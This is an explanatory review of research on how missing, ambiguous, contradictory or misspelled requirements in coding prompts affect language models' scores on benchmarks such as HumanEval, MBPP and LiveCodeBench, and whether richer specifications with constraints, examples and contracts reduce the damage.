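# Do Richer Problem Specifications Make Language Models More Robust to Prompt Defects?

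## What are prompt defects, rich specifications and robustness?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including code, in response to a written instruction called a prompt. A prompt defect is a missing, vague or contradictory requirement in a task description, or a typing or formatting error. A rich specification is a task description that supplements prose with one or more of explicit constraints, input-output formats, worked examples and contracts. A model is robust to a defect to the extent that the defect doesn't worsen its results. Most research on how specifications affect robustness concerns code generation, because researchers can check the model's answer by running tests.

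### One task in two versions

Here is a small programming task in a brief version:

> Write a function that returns the second largest distinct number in a list.

Because of the word "distinct", the two nines in the list [9, 9, 4] count once and the right answer is 4, but a program that sorts the list and takes the second entry from the top gets 9. The sentence doesn't specify a result for an empty list or for [7, 7], so a program that returns nothing there fits it as well as one that stops with an error. This is called underspecification, which means that several programs with different behaviour all satisfy the description. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, says that the model is then guessing what the developer wants. It adds that human programmers have long been in the same position, relying on a sparse help file and many unwritten assumptions whenever they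 use someone else's library.

The same task as a rich specification might look like this:

```
Write a function second_largest(nums) that returns the
second largest distinct number in a list.

Constraints:    2 <= length of nums <= 1000
                -10^9 <= each number <= 10^9
Input:          one list of integers
Output:         one integer
Examples:       second_largest([4, 9, 7]) returns 7
                second_largest([9, 9, 4]) returns 4
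Precondition:   nums contains at least two different values
Postcondition:  the result occurs in nums, and exactly one
                distinct value in nums is greater than it
```

The last two entries form a contract. Bertrand Meyer, who created the Eiffel programming language, introduced design by contract on the model of a business agreement. The caller must make sure that the precondition holds before the program runs, and the program must then satisfy the postcondition. If a caller passes in [7, 7], the precondition fails and the program no longer has to satisfy the postcondition. A contract may also contain an invariant, a condition that holds throughout, though a function this small hardly needs one. Programmers devised contracts for designing and checking software, but the same lines can go into a prompt to guide generation.

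A postcondition covers every permitted input, whereas an example fixes the answer for only one, but a formal statement can still be incomplete. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates this with an automatic check that no element of a sorting function's result is larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list passes that check. The postcondition above would be incomplete in a similar way without the words "the result occurs in nums", because 8 would then be an acceptable answer for [4, 9, 7].

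The rich version specifies how to handle repeated numbers in three places: the word "distinct", the second example and the postcondition. Stating the same requirement in more than one part of a specification is called redundancy. One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, lacks it. The task asks for the second smallest element of a list, and its prose doesn't mention duplicates. Only an example covers them, in which the list [1, 1] gives None, Python's value for "nothing". Two published attempts at the task get this case wrong, although the example was in the prompt both times. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of plausible but wrong programs written by models, reprints one that sorts the list and returns the second entry, which gives 1. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2024) prints an attempt by another model, DeepSeek-Coder2,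 that gives the same wrong answer.

### Five defects

The table applies five defects to the brief version of the task.

| Defect | The request after the change | Effect on the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompleteness | Write a function that returns the second largest number in a list. | Lost: for [9, 9, 4], both 9 and 4 are defensible |
| Ambiguity | Write a function that returns the number that comes second in a list. | Blurred: second by size or second by position |
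| Contradiction | Write a function that returns the second largest distinct number in a list, counting repeats separately. | Added, in conflict with the rest |
| Vaguer vocabulary | Write a function that gives back the second biggest different value in a collection. | Mostly kept, in looser words |
| Formatting noise | Wriet a function that retruns the second largest distinct nubmer in a list | Kept, with errors on the surface |

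*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) defines the first three. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it leaves the response to any possible class of input undefined. By this definition, the original one-sentence request was incomplete even before anyone altered it, because it didn't define the response to [7, 7].

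Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, use a different set of prompt defects. They make a prompt incomplete by deleting only one explicit constraint, such as a bound, an ordering rule or an edge case, and keeping the text grammatical. They make the vocabulary vaguer by replacing precise terms with broader ones and renaming functions and parameters, while keeping every explicit constraint. Formatting noise covers misspellings, missing colons and brackets, and broken indentation.

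Removing constraints takes information away, while the vocabulary and formatting changes are meant to alter only the wording. In practice, rewording can also remove information. Akli and colleagues allow the vocabulary change to drop type annotations, the labels that show whether a parameter is a number or text. Larbi and colleagues turn a request for "the n smallest items from a dataset" into an ambiguous request for "the smallest of a data group", which also omits the n.

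A deletion can also leave the task's meaning intact if the rest of the prompt supplies the missing detail. One HumanEval task in the study by Akli and colleagues is to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. Their mutation, the deliberate change that introduces the defect, reduces this to inserting the number "into the input list". But the example below the sentence still shows where the number goes, with [1, 2, 3] becoming [1, 4, 2, 4, 3].

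Software engineers described the first three defects long before language models existed. In 1985, Meyer, known for design by contract, published a list of "seven sins" of specification writers. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, said in its 1998 guidance that software requirements should be unambiguous, complete and consistent. Larbi and colleagues chose their three defects because the literature on requirements reports them as the most common faults.

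*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer classification based on research papers and industry guidelines, has six dimensions. Ambiguous instructions, underspecified constraints and conflicting instructions fall under "Specification & Intent", and typing and syntax errors under "Structure & Formatting". Vaguer vocabulary has no entry of its own but is closest to ambiguity. The other four dimensions cover problems such as malicious input, forgotten context, slow prompts and poor maintenance, which have little to do with how fully someone describes a task.

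Tian and colleagues also count something as a defect only if it causes failure in a particular setting, with a given model and given criteria for success, so a typo that causes no failures is not a defect. In the code-generation experiments, "defect" instead means the flaw in the text, and the experiments measure whether that flaw does harm.

### How researchers measure robustness

In the usual experiment, researchers take a task with a known set of tests, mutate its prompt, and run the programs the model writes from the original and mutated prompts against those tests.

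Language models usually write the mutations too, so someone has to check them. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 produce theirs and five researchers review them. The reviewers rated 85% as natural and found the intended defect in 93%, and the team repaired the rest by hand. Akli and colleagues mainly used a second model as judge, with a manual check of 100 cases. The judge accepted nearly all the vocabulary and formatting changes but only 85% to 89% of the constraint removals. The other removals did not delete exactly one requirement.

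Because the tests stay fixed to the original task, a model succeeds only by recovering the original intention, whatever the mutated text says. If a model receives the contradictory request in the table and returns 9 for [9, 9, 4], it fails even though it has followed half of its instructions. One of the contradictory prompts by Larbi and colleagues is a request for the n smallest items with the addition "but return one item only", and a program that obeys the addition cannot pass tests written for n items. A lower score under contradiction can therefore reflect both confusion and obedience to the wrong clause.

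The score itself is Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes every test. It is the simplest case of a measure that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made standard. They generate n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n is correct:

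pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this shrinks to c/n, the fraction of programs that pass. Akli and colleagues generate a single program per task, with the model always taking its most probable next token, and their Pass@1 is simply the percentage of tasks solved.

Pass@1 misses errors that the tests don't check for. If no test for second_largest contains a repeated number, the sort-and-take-second program passes, and deleting "distinct" from the prompt appears harmless. Older benchmarks carry this risk. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that a larger test suite for HumanEval lowered Pass@1 by up to 19.3%, with the prompts unchanged.

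Three further measures describe what a defect does:

- The net change is Pass@1 with the defective prompt minus Pass@1 with the original, in percentage points.
- The break rate is the share of tasks solved with the original prompt that fail with the defective one.
- The repair rate is the share of tasks failed with the original prompt that pass with the defective one.

Say a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. A mutation breaks 12 of the 60 and repairs 4 of the other 40. Pass@1 falls to 52%, a net change of −8 points, with a break rate of 20% and a repair rate of 10%. If P is the original Pass@1 as a fraction, then

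net change = (1 − P) × repair rate − P × break rate.

As the formula shows, the net change can mislead on its own, because a value near zero may mean either that the mutation altered nothing or that it broke about as many tasks as it repaired. A model's original score also limits how far it can fall. StarCoder2-15B, one of the models that Akli and colleagues tested, solves 6.8% of the problems in their harder benchmark with the original prompts, so no defect could lower its score there by more than 6.8 points.

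Akli and colleagues count the broken and repaired tasks and report the ratio of repairs to breaks, but this ratio depends on how many tasks the model solved originally. If 10% of solved tasks break and 10% of unsolved tasks are repaired, a model that solved half its tasks shows one repair for every break, while a model that solved 90% shows one for every nine. Rates are therefore fairer for comparing benchmarks of unequal difficulty. They still reflect some chance, because almost any edit to a prompt can make a borderline program pass or fail, and Akli and colleagues concede that small individual flips may be due to chance alone.

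### What the three benchmarks put in the prompt

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with tests. Most of the evidence on prompt defects comes from three benchmarks, which differ greatly in how much text they give the model.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has the briefest descriptions. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected its 974 tasks from crowdworkers, who usually described each task in one sentence. The original prompts also showed the model three tests, which serve as examples, so how brief an MBPP prompt is depends on whether the experimenter includes them.

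Some of these sentences were defective from the start, so an "original" prompt in these experiments is not necessarily free of defects. One is a request to count the squares in a rectangle, with no definition of what counts as a square. Austin and colleagues edited part of the collection by hand, and on 100 tasks that appear in both versions their model's score rose from 63% to 79%. Clearer wording cannot explain the whole gain, since the editors also standardised function signatures and made sure the tests matched the text.

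HumanEval consists of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. Each prompt contains a function signature (the function's name and parameters) and a docstring (a short explanation placed inside a Python function). Akli and colleagues report that the descriptions average 231 characters. Docstrings often include examples, but the number and format vary, and some have none. The prompts have no separate section for constraints.

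*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark with rich specifications. It takes problems from three programming-contest websites, where thousands of contestants have already tested the clarity of the statements by working through them. A typical problem has several paragraphs of prose, a list of numerical constraints, a description of the input and output, and sample inputs and outputs, often with an explanation of how one leads to the other. The benchmark leaves out problems that accept more than one correct answer. Constraints such as "2 ≤ n ≤ 1000" act as preconditions, although they aren't labelled that way. The format doesn't include formal postconditions, so results from LiveCodeBench are far better evidence about constraints, formats and examples than about full contracts.

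### Accuracy and robustness are different questions

The claim that rich specifications "help" could mean two things, either of which can be true without the other. Models may solve more tasks when they get more detail, or a defect may do less damage when the surrounding detail is there.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks from brief descriptions, and 50% when the descriptions contain a defect. With rich specifications of the same tasks, it solves 80% without the defect and 70% with it. The richer specifications raise accuracy by 20 points, but the defect still lowers it by 10. If the model instead solved 60% with rich specifications and 59% once the defect was added, the extra detail would not raise accuracy without the defect, but it would reduce the defect's effect from 10 points to 1.

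Telling these cases apart requires testing brief and rich prompts on the same tasks, each with and without the defect. Comparing HumanEval with LiveCodeBench doesn't do this because their tasks differ. In the experiments by Akli and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 solves 95.7% of HumanEval and 51.1% of LiveCodeBench from the original prompts. LiveCodeBench's contest problems are much harder, so this gap doesn't show that detail makes models worse. Brief prompts are fragile in these experiments, but a smaller loss from defects on LiveCodeBench could likewise come from the richer text or from something else about the problems.

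## How much do defects hurt when a task is described in a few sentences?

When a task is described briefly, a defect can lower a model's score by anywhere from a few points to most of its value. The size of the drop depends largely on how much information the defect removes.

### Early measurements

Larbi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and a small and a large version each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 on their incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory versions of HumanEval and MBPP. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now far behind the best. The table gives GPT-4's Pass@1 on HumanEval and the range of losses across all seven models, in percentage points.

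| Description | GPT-4 on HumanEval | Loss on HumanEval, seven models | Loss on MBPP, seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.8% | | |
| Incomplete | 45.1% | 12.8 to 28.7 | 12.3 to 28.2 |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% | 13.4 to 39.0 | 11.6 to 23.0 |
| Contradictory | 6.7% | 33.5 to 77.5 | 17.1 to 35.6 |

The ranges partly reflect differences in the models' scores on the original prompts. CodeLlama-7B lost the fewest points to incomplete HumanEval prompts, 12.8, but it had solved only 37.8% of the original tasks, so it lost about a third of its score. The large Qwen2.5 model lost 24.9 points from 86.0%, which is a smaller share. None of the seven models, regardless of size, solved even 10% of the contradictory HumanEval tasks.

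One MBPP task, which asks for the volume of a triangular prism, shows how the programs go wrong. When the word "triangular" was removed, a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. The ambiguous version described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the resulting program computed only the area of a triangle. The contradictory version asked for a computed result and also a written formula, and the program returned both.

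On HumanEval, most of the wrong programs ran without crashing. With contradictory prompts, 89% of GPT-4's programs ran to the end and gave wrong results. Crashes caused a larger share of the failures on MBPP. When the large Qwen2.5 model received incomplete MBPP prompts, its Pass@1 fell by 19.1 points and its crash rate rose by 13.9 points, which accounts for most of the loss. Larbi and colleagues collected 3,114 errors from the larger models, and 2,573 of them were type errors, which Python raises when, for example, a function receives the wrong number of arguments. The incomplete version of the "n smallest items" task is "Write a function to get items from a dataset". A natural program for it takes one argument, but the tests supply two, so it crashes whether or not its logic is right.

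Larbi and colleagues also caution that the models may have seen the original tasks in training, in which case a rewrite removes that familiarity along with the information.

### Smaller defects do less damage

The incomplete prompts in that study often lack several things at once. For example, HumanEval's greatest-common-divisor task includes a typed function signature and two worked examples. The incomplete version, "Write a program that calculate the common divisor with two values", omits the signature, the examples and the word "greatest".

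Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, aimed to delete exactly one constraint per task, and their ten models' scores on MBPP fell by 5.1 to 10.8 points. Larbi and colleagues also tested four of these models, which had nearly the same original scores in both studies. The four lost 12.3 to 16.2 points with Larbi and colleagues' incomplete prompts, but only 6.5 to 8.2 points when a single constraint was deleted. Vaguer vocabulary lowered the ten models' MBPP scores by 1.5 to 3.2 points, and formatting noise lowered them by at most 1.6. Typing errors may matter more to a weak model. Yu (2026), in *Prompt robustness in code generation*, found that they harmed the performance of CodeT5+ more than synonyms or omissions did. CodeT5+ is a small older model that solved only about a quarter of the MBPP tasks in the test.

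Ambiguity follows the same pattern. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark with one ambiguity inserted at one place in each task. For example, "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" leaves open whether "it" means the sorted list or the original one. Depending on the kind of ambiguity, GPT-4 lost 3.7 to 12.6 points on Orchid's HumanEval tasks, compared with 39.0 points on the freer rewrites by Larbi and colleagues. The test suites and settings differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. A single ambiguity can still have a large effect, as when unclear grammar lowered Claude 3.5's score by 31 points, though it lowered each of the other five models' scores by less than 4.

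### Newer models on the same defective prompts

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on Larbi and colleagues' rewrites of MBPP task descriptions. They used MBPP+, which contains 378 MBPP tasks with more extensive tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.7% of the tasks from the original descriptions, but its score fell by 40.6 points with incomplete descriptions, 35.7 with ambiguous ones and 66.8 with contradictory ones. The other two models lost between 37 and 44 points to incompleteness and ambiguity, and about 65 to contradiction. All three lost much less on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, where the prompts had different, milder defects.

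Among the older models, the large Qwen2.5 scored highest on MBPP, with 50.3% on the original descriptions and 31.2% on the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.7% and 39.1%. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that models have improved much more on clear descriptions than on defective ones. Ability can only help so much when information is missing, since even an excellent programmer has to guess that the function should take n if the prompt no longer mentions it.

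Extra attempts recover little of the loss. When Richter and Papadakis sampled 25 programs per task and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 33 to 63 points lower on the defective descriptions than on the originals, which also got 25 attempts each.

### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis found that when a request has two reasonable readings, a model that answers it ten times often doesn't use both. Several tools depend on both readings appearing. ClarifyGPT, for instance, has a model write several programs for the same prompt and asks the user a question if the programs behave differently.

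Richter and Papadakis run the sampled programs on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs, so each group represents one reading of the task. Semantic collapse means all the programs fall into a single group. This does no harm if the shared reading is the intended one. They call the collapse detrimental if none of the programs passes the tests.

Their example is the original, unmutated description of MBPP's task 294, which asks for the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, meaning one that mixes integers, decimals and text. In the list [3, 7.5, "pear", 5], the largest number is 7.5 and the largest integer is 5, while a program that compares everything as text would return "pear", which comes last in alphabetical order. The description allows all three answers, but the tests accept only the largest integer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that return the largest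 number. A tool like ClarifyGPT treats ten programs that all return 7.5 as a sign that the task is clear, so it never asks which answer is wanted.

With ten programs per task, detrimental collapse affected about 10% of the original MBPP+ tasks, and 16% for the worst model. When the descriptions were defective, it affected between 23% and 55% of tasks, depending on the model and the defect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share rose from 11% to 23% under ambiguity, 32% under incompleteness and 50% under contradiction.

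The programs did become more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two programs for the same task disagree on a random test input was 2.8 times as high as with the original descriptions. Disagreement between programs is therefore a useful warning that the description may be unclear, but agreement is poor evidence that it was clear.

Ten samples can't prove that a model has only one reading. If it produces some other reading with probability ε, the chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To bring that chance down to δ, one needs

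k = log δ / log(1 − ε)

samples, rounded up. With k = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε comes to about 0.26. Ten matching programs thus rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model would produce more than about a quarter of the time. Lowering ε to 1% takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 tasks, compared with about $13 for ten samples. More sampling does uncover some alternatives: going from 10 to 25 samples lowered GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse on the original tasks from 11.1% to 8.5%.

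Collapse also limits what clarifying questions can achieve. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs behaved differently, and a second model with access to the intended program answered. The pass rate rose from 32.7% to 51.3% for incomplete descriptions and from 36.4% to 51.3% for ambiguous ones, but only from 11.2% to 13.8% for contradictory ones. The pass rate with the original descriptions was 75.8%. Many tasks never triggered a question, and some questions didn't address the main misunderstanding. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists.

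### Why contradiction scores need care

Contradictions cause the largest losses in the work of both Larbi and Richter, but these losses are also the hardest to interpret, because some of the contradictory prompts cannot be followed without failing the original task's tests. For example, HumanEval's flip_case function swaps capitals and small letters, so that "Hello" becomes "hELLO". In the version that Larbi and colleagues list as contradictory, the instruction is to capitalise the small letters and leave the capitals alone. This instruction is consistent, but it describes a different function, which turns "Hello" into "HELLO", so every correct implementation fails the tests. Another of their prompts adds a second parameter, ignore_case, to a function that the tests call with one argument, so code that copies the new signature as written crashes.

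GPT-4's 6.7% is therefore weak evidence that contradictions confused it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, avoided this problem by recording which instruction a model follows. They gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for its value at a point where the descriptions give different results. They also swapped the order of the descriptions across trials so that position would not decide the outcome. At least in these small problems, models nearly always followed one of the descriptions. Only 0.7% to 5.1% of answers, depending on the model, matched neither.

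Models released in 2026 often report a conflict as well. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ten short programming prompts, each with rules that no program can satisfy together. One prompt asks for a shop's checkout function. Orders of $50 or more ship free, and a customer who puts more in the cart must never pay less. But a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so any program must break one of the rules.

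Each task's rules conflicted, so all 30 programs broke at least one, yet all of them passed the tests that the models had written for their own code. The models mentioned the conflict in 25 of the 30 accompanying summaries. Tests that accept only one resolution could fail most of these programs and would not detect any of the 25 warnings. Comparing programs from different models would rarely have revealed the conflict either, because all three models resolved it the same way in nine of the ten tasks.

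### Can models tell that a description is defective?

A programmer who notices that a request is unclear can ask about it. To find out whether models notice, Larbi and colleagues mixed 300 original descriptions with 300 defective ones and asked each model to label them clear or unclear. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every label is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every label is wrong. Let TP be the number of defective descriptions that the model calls unclear, FN the defective ones it calls clear, TN the clear ones it calls clear and FP the clear ones it calls unclear. Then

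MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The seven models scored between −0.1 and 0.47, where a model that labels 225 of the 300 descriptions on each side correctly would score 0.5. GPT-4 reached 0.55 on HumanEval when it had to name the type of defect in the unclear descriptions. Most models found contradictions easiest to recognise and ambiguity hardest.

Somewhat newer models also did badly in the detection experiment by Akli and colleagues, where they had to label each description as clean, vague, missing a constraint or badly formatted. GPT-5-mini scored 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.36, or 0.41 after seeing four labelled examples. A far smaller model reached 0.745 after the researchers trained it on thousands of labelled descriptions, but it had an advantage because the test defects came from the same process as its training data. It had most trouble telling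 clean descriptions from those with a missing constraint, because a sentence can still read normally after a deletion.

Some apparent mistakes in this experiment were correct judgements. The trained model flagged 33 original MBPP descriptions as underspecified, and the researchers agreed in 24 cases. One of the 24 is "Filter a dictionary based on values", which leaves out which values to keep. A model that flags this description is right, but it is marked wrong because the scoring treats the description as clean.

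Models can also err by flagging clear descriptions as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged between 94% and 100% of the ambiguous descriptions in Orchid, but Yang and colleagues found that only about half of the descriptions it flagged were actually ambiguous. A model that flagged every description would do about as well.

The most recent result is far better. Shashank took 20 problems from HumanEvalComm, a variant of HumanEval with deliberately defective prompts, and told a current Claude model to ask questions before coding. The model asked questions on 56 of the 60 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete versions and on only 1 of the 20 originals, an MCC of about 0.85. This was a single run on 80 short prompts. The instruction to ask probably mattered, and the model may have recognised the original HumanEval tasks, which have been public since 2021.

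After noticing a defect, a model must still ask the right questions, and on larger jobs it must also understand the answers and build the software. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ClarifyCodeBench* that models that are good at writing code aren't necessarily good at asking the right questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let nine recent models question a simulated client about 100 incomplete software requests before they started work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, then delivered software that passed every acceptance test for 67 of the requests, and the weakest did so for 39.

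## Do the same defects do less harm in richly specified problems?

Akli and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to HumanEval's short docstrings and LiveCodeBench's long contest statements. Deleting one constraint lowered the average score of ten models by 11.8 points on HumanEval, but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. However, many individual LiveCodeBench tasks went from solved to unsolved despite the small net change, and a later experiment with other models found a narrower gap between the two benchmarks.

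### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered all 164 HumanEval problems and all 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench's sixth release. According to systems-analysis.ru, that release contains problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

GPT-5-mini wrote up to three mutations of each description, one with a constraint deleted, one with vaguer vocabulary and one with formatting noise. The vaguer versions had one to five wording changes. The researchers left out a version if the description had nothing suitable to change, which gave them 3,651 mutated prompts, 487 for HumanEval and 3,164 for LiveCodeBench.

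In one LiveCodeBench problem, an array of distinct positive integers is "k-avoiding" if no two of them add up to k, and the task is to find the smallest possible sum of such an array of length n. The mutated version has only "an array of integers", which drops both "distinct" and "positive", although the rule was to remove a single requirement. Taken literally, the new task has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low. But the prompt still includes an example where the answer for n = 2 and k = 6 is 3. A careful reader can recover both missing words from this example, because 3 fits 1 + 2, whereas repeated numbers would allow 1 + 1 = 2.

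Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the ten models tested, also judged the mutations. It rated only 61% of the constraint removals on LiveCodeBench as something a real user might write, compared with 81% on HumanEval. Three researchers checked 100 mutations by hand and rated 97% as following the rules and 86% as natural. But the sample covered three benchmarks and three kinds of mutation, so it included only about 11 of the 1,055 constraint removals on LiveCodeBench.

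Faulty mutations can't explain the gap between the benchmarks. The judge rejected 11% of the removals on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench. Even if those did no harm, the valid removals would cause an average loss of about 13.3 points on HumanEval and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench.

Three of the ten models were small open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), five were open models with 15 to 34 billion, and the other two were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All ten are now well behind the best models. The highest original score on LiveCodeBench in this experiment was 52.5%, while the evaluation company Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.5% on its version of the benchmark in September 2026.

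Akli and colleagues report that the models always took the most probable next token, but this is doubtful for GPT-5-mini. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster quotes an error message that only a temperature of 1 is supported, and gives a fix for GPT-5-mini that omits the temperature setting. At that temperature, tokens are chosen partly at random, so some of GPT-5-mini's results would have changed even if the prompts had stayed the same.

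### How many points the models lost

The table gives the average net change that Akli and colleagues report for the ten models, in percentage points.

| Mutation | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer vocabulary | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The figure of −1.5 seems to be a slip, since the ten models' individual results for formatting noise on HumanEval average −1.05. The other five averages agree with the individual results, four of which look like this:

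| Model and benchmark | Original Pass@1 | Constraint removed | Vaguer vocabulary | Formatting noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval | 72.6% | −15.3 | −12.2 | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval | 85.4% | −12.2 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, LiveCodeBench | 32.0% | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | 96.3% | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 |
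| GPT-5-mini, LiveCodeBench | 52.5% | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 95.7% | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | 51.1% | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

One HumanEval task counts for 0.6 points, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's 1.2-point gain from formatting noise amounts to two tasks. Akli and colleagues write that every change on LiveCodeBench stayed within 2 points, but GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points in their own results.

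Removing a constraint lowered scores by fewer points on LiveCodeBench partly because the models' original scores were lower there, averaging 24% compared with 73% on HumanEval. As a share of those scores, the drop was about 4% on LiveCodeBench and 16% on HumanEval, which is still a large gap.

More text doesn't reliably mean smaller losses. MBPP's descriptions are even briefer than HumanEval's. Yet removing a constraint lowered MBPP scores by an average of 7.9 points, less than on HumanEval, though the share of the original score lost was about the same, at 17%. Vaguer vocabulary lowered MBPP scores by 2.4 points, about a third of the loss on HumanEval.

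One reason for HumanEval's larger loss may be that its prompts contain function names, which the vocabulary mutation also changes. In Akli and colleagues' example, "intersperse" becomes "place_between". They reran HumanEval with the reworded docstrings but the original function names. In their results, rewording alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and renaming lowered them by a further 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with the reworded docstrings, and its score dropped, by 7.3 points, only when the names changed as well. Akli and colleagues suggest that a familiar name can act as a retrieval cue, leading a model to reproduce a solution it has seen before. If so, some of HumanEval's apparent fragility comes from lost recall and has little to do with how clearly the prompt describes the task.

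When HumanEval problems lost a constraint, between 89% and 98% of the programs still ran, depending on the model, so most of the extra failures were wrong answers rather than crashes. The corresponding figures for LiveCodeBench are hard to believe. In every case, the share of programs that ran is 0.1 points above the share that passed all the tests, which would mean that hardly any program ran and gave a wrong answer.

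The stronger models were somewhat more robust on HumanEval, although none of them was immune. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 10% of their original scores, while the three small models lost an average of 20% and the five larger open models 18%. Akli and colleagues conclude that a model's size gives no consistent protection, and point out that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points. This is true in points, but those two models started from much higher scores than most of the others.

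### Broken and repaired tasks

The table gives Akli and colleagues' counts of broken and repaired tasks, averaged over the ten models.

| Mutation and benchmark | Tasks broken | Tasks repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint removed, HumanEval (164 tasks) | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Constraint removed, LiveCodeBench (1,055 tasks) | 38.7 | 29.4 |
| Vaguer vocabulary, HumanEval | 19.5 | 7.9 |
| Vaguer vocabulary, LiveCodeBench | 43.0 | 41.1 |

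On HumanEval, removing a constraint repaired about one task for every five it broke. On LiveCodeBench, repairs offset most of the breaks. Akli and colleagues report a ratio of repairs to breaks of 0.89 for constraint removal and 0.99 for vaguer vocabulary. These figures average the ten models' ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that solve few tasks. StarCoder2-15B, for instance, had 24 repairs and 12 breaks, a ratio of 2. Adding up repairs and breaks across all ten models gives 0.76 for constraint removal and 0.96 for vaguer vocabulary.

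The list of counts has a row for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't in the experiment. The row almost certainly belongs to GPT-5-mini. It lists 17 breaks and 1 repair on HumanEval, which would take GPT-5-mini from 158 solved tasks to 142, matching its score of 86.6%.

Removing a constraint from the LiveCodeBench prompts broke 105 tasks for GPT-5-mini and repaired 65. For Claude Sonnet 4, it broke 69 and repaired 54. Random decoding should add about as many repairs as breaks. If the two were equally likely, an imbalance as large as Claude Sonnet 4's would occur by chance about one time in five, but one as large as GPT-5-mini's only about three times in a thousand. So the missing constraints probably harmed at least one model, even with the rest of the contest statement in place.

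Formatting noise (typing and layout errors) is a useful comparison because it removes no requirements. Akli and colleagues report 1,001 repairs and 1,154 breaks on LiveCodeBench across the ten models, more than the constraint and vocabulary mutations can account for. That leaves 296 repairs and 338 breaks, and the difference between them matches the net loss from formatting noise. If formatting noise caused these, it broke about 34 tasks per model and repaired about 30, nearly as many as removing a constraint did. Many of the repairs and breaks on LiveCodeBench would then come from the models' sensitivity to any edit at all.

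The benchmarks differ less in breaks than in net score changes. Removing a constraint broke about 20% of the originally solved tasks on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench scores stayed nearly level because repairs offset most of the breaks, which requires many failed tasks to repair. A model that already solves 90% of the benchmark has few such tasks, so breaks would lower its score almost one for one.

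### The explanation from prompt structure

Akli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the structure of the prompt and isn't a fixed property of a model. They attribute the small losses on LiveCodeBench to redundancy, because a requirement deleted from one part of a contest statement often remains in another. They emphasize the examples, which survive the deletion and often imply the missing constraint, as in the k-avoiding problem. They also found that a good deal of the models' attention goes to the format and example sections of LiveCodeBench prompts.

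The scores fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the two benchmarks contain different problems. Akli and colleagues warn that their result for LiveCodeBench may not generalise.

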